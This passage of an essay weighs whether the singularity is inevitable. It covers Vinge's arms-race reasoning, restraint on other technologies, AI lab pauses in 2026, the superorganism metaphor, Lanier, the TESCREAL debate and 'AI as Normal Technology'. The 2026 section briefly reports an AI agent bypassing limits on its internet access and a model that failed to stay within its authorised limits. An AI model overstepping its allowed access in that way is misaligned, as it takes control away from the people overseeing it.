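Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else succeeds first, even if every government fears the result. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules built into the machines, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than unrestricted ones.

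Yudkowsky once held a similar view. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. By 2023 he was calling for governments to stop all large training runs, by force if necessary. Unlike ordinary computing, these runs need thousands of scarce chips in buildings that are hard to hide.

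Vinge's reasoning assumes that building a superhuman machine is a country's best choice whatever others do. Suppose there are two countries, and each gets 10 if it alone has the machine, 2 if both have one, 5 if neither does, and 0 if only the other does. Each country then does better by building, since 10 beats 5 and 2 beats 0. Now suppose that if either or both build, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 20, or 6 on average. Building is still better if the other country builds (−4 against −6), but worse if it doesn't (4 against 5).

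| Value to country A | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds off | 5 | −6 |
| A builds | 4 | −4 |

Country A now does best by copying B. Both would prefer a ban if each could check that the other was keeping it. But this holds only if both put the chance of disaster above 25%. A government that puts the chance at 5% expects to gain 9 by building alone, and will break the ban.

### Technologies that people held back

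The record on other dangerous technologies is mixed.

| Technology | What happened | What made restraint easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them; in 1963 President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | Great military value, but scarce materials and visible plants |
| Biological weapons | Most countries joined a ban agreed in 1972, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale | Easy to hide, but hard to use in war |
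| Human cloning | No confirmed birth, though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 | Little to gain |
| Gene-edited babies | A Chinese scientist announced the first in 2018, and China jailed him | Little to gain so far |

Nuclear weapons are the best comparison because they give their owners a large advantage. Treaties and pressure slowed their spread a great deal, contrary to what Vinge's reasoning suggests. But a nuclear treaty is useful if it keeps the number of owners small, whereas a single superhuman machine would prove Vinge right. Better software also keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a limit on chips would have to become stricter every year to stay effective.

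### The pauses of 2026

AI companies provided a direct test of inevitability in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access in September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

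Company heads also called for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Both lead companies near the front of the field, which would lose less from a general slowdown than companies trying to catch up.

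Other events support Vinge. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, which is Vinge's reasoning applied to one company. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, within a week of restarting its largest run. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The accord that he and six technology companies signed that month is voluntary and covers internal controls and auditors, but not the speed of development.

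The pauses show that companies will give up weeks of progress after an alarming incident, even when no law requires it, but not that they would let themselves fall behind their competitors. A much harder test would be a pause of a year or more by the leading American and Chinese developers, with inspections. Even that might not settle whether the singularity is inevitable, because Vinge's claim has no deadline and any pause can count as a delay. Delay could still be valuable, and Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, which people can start in better or worse ways.

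### The body politic

The comparison of society to an organism has a long political history. Heylighen gives the example of the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed the common people by telling them that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, because the whole body would die. Sociologists influenced by Marx rejected the comparison for hiding the conflict between rulers and ruled. Defenders of free markets rejected it for reducing people to cells, which they saw as an excuse for regimes like those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Yet Spencer concluded that society exists for the benefit of its members, because only they can feel.

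Heylighen gave his fullest answer in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism* (2000). He argued that specialisation gives people more choice of work and education, while growing dependence makes it harder for any one organisation to dominate the rest. The Soviet economy was unlike an organism because it lacked feedback. Planners issued orders with little regard for the results, and could not work out how many left shoes people needed. He also applied the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a system can handle varied problems only if its responses are equally varied. A society where everyone thought alike would therefore cope badly. Even ants find food more efficiently when some stray from the trail. His later paper, *The Global Superorganism*, likewise predicts more freedom and diversity.

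Ashby's law is a good argument for variety but a weak one for freedom, since the parts of a system can differ greatly without choosing their roles, as liver cells and nerve cells do. The argument about feedback is also weaker now, because a government that can read phone records and payments knows far more about its people than Soviet planners did. The trend that Heylighen relied on did not continue either. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, reported that freedom declined worldwide every year from 2006 to 2024.

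### Lanier's "Digital Maoism"

The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2006), in *Digital Maoism*, attacked the belief that an online crowd is all-wise. Wikipedia described him as a film director because he had once made a short experimental film, and whenever he corrected this, someone changed it back. He objected mainly to how people used such sites. A page that collected stories from other aggregators gave a record for eating ice cream as much prominence as an earthquake in Java. He feared that people would lower their own standards to make the collective look intelligent, and that institutions would use the collective to avoid responsibility.

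Lanier thought a collective could be smarter than an individual if it did not choose its own questions, if a simple result such as a number could measure the quality of its answers, and if individuals controlled the quality of its information. This fits later experiments on crowds quite well. Crowds do well at estimating quantities, but the better Wikipedia articles have editors who discuss their work.

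Lanier's title was much less accurate, since nobody forces anyone to edit an encyclopedia. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales replied that individuals write the articles using their own judgement, and the legal scholar Yochai Benkler called voluntary cooperation "the polar opposite of Maoism". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2006), in *Response to Jaron Lanier's Digital Maoism*, was more sympathetic and compared trust in the collective with blind faith in God or a dictator. Lanier's economic complaint has lasted better. He observed that sites collecting other people's writing were growing richer than the people who wrote it, and the makers of language models now face the same accusation.

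### The TESCREAL debate

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper criticising the goal of building artificial general intelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how that goal came to dominate AI. "TESCREAL" is Gebru and Torres's acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements' aims include improving human beings with technology, settling space and making the far future as good as possible.

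Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the goal of building artificial general intelligence come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and that its racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survive in the movement. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. The movement has real connections to both eugenics and AI developers. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

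Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Globaia notes that not everyone connected with these movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know of the connection. Gebru and Torres can accept this, since their claim is about what drives the race to general AI. A bigger difficulty is that the bundle includes people like Yudkowsky, who want the race stopped. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also pursue general AI, which profit and national rivalry would explain without any link to British or American eugenics. The movements probably influenced who started the leading Western companies and how those companies talk about their work, but the race doesn't seem to depend on them.

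A goal can have bad origins without being bad, just as a forecast can have religious origins without being false. Gebru and Torres's practical advice does not depend on the history. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can then develop safety procedures for them. Engineers can check a system that reads X-rays against known diagnoses, but no comparable set of cases covers everything a general system might do.

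### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the Internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguished between new AI methods, the products that use them, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI's economic effects to lag far behind its abilities in the laboratory. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

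The economic part has done well so far. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly ten years to reach 80%, although adoption often speeds up in the middle. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

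The predictions about ability look weaker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests, so this does not quite refute the predictions. The attack on Hugging Face also counts against their confidence in ordinary security measures, though OpenAI regained control.

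The argument about slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies, which don't need new buildings or retrained customers to use a new model in their own research.
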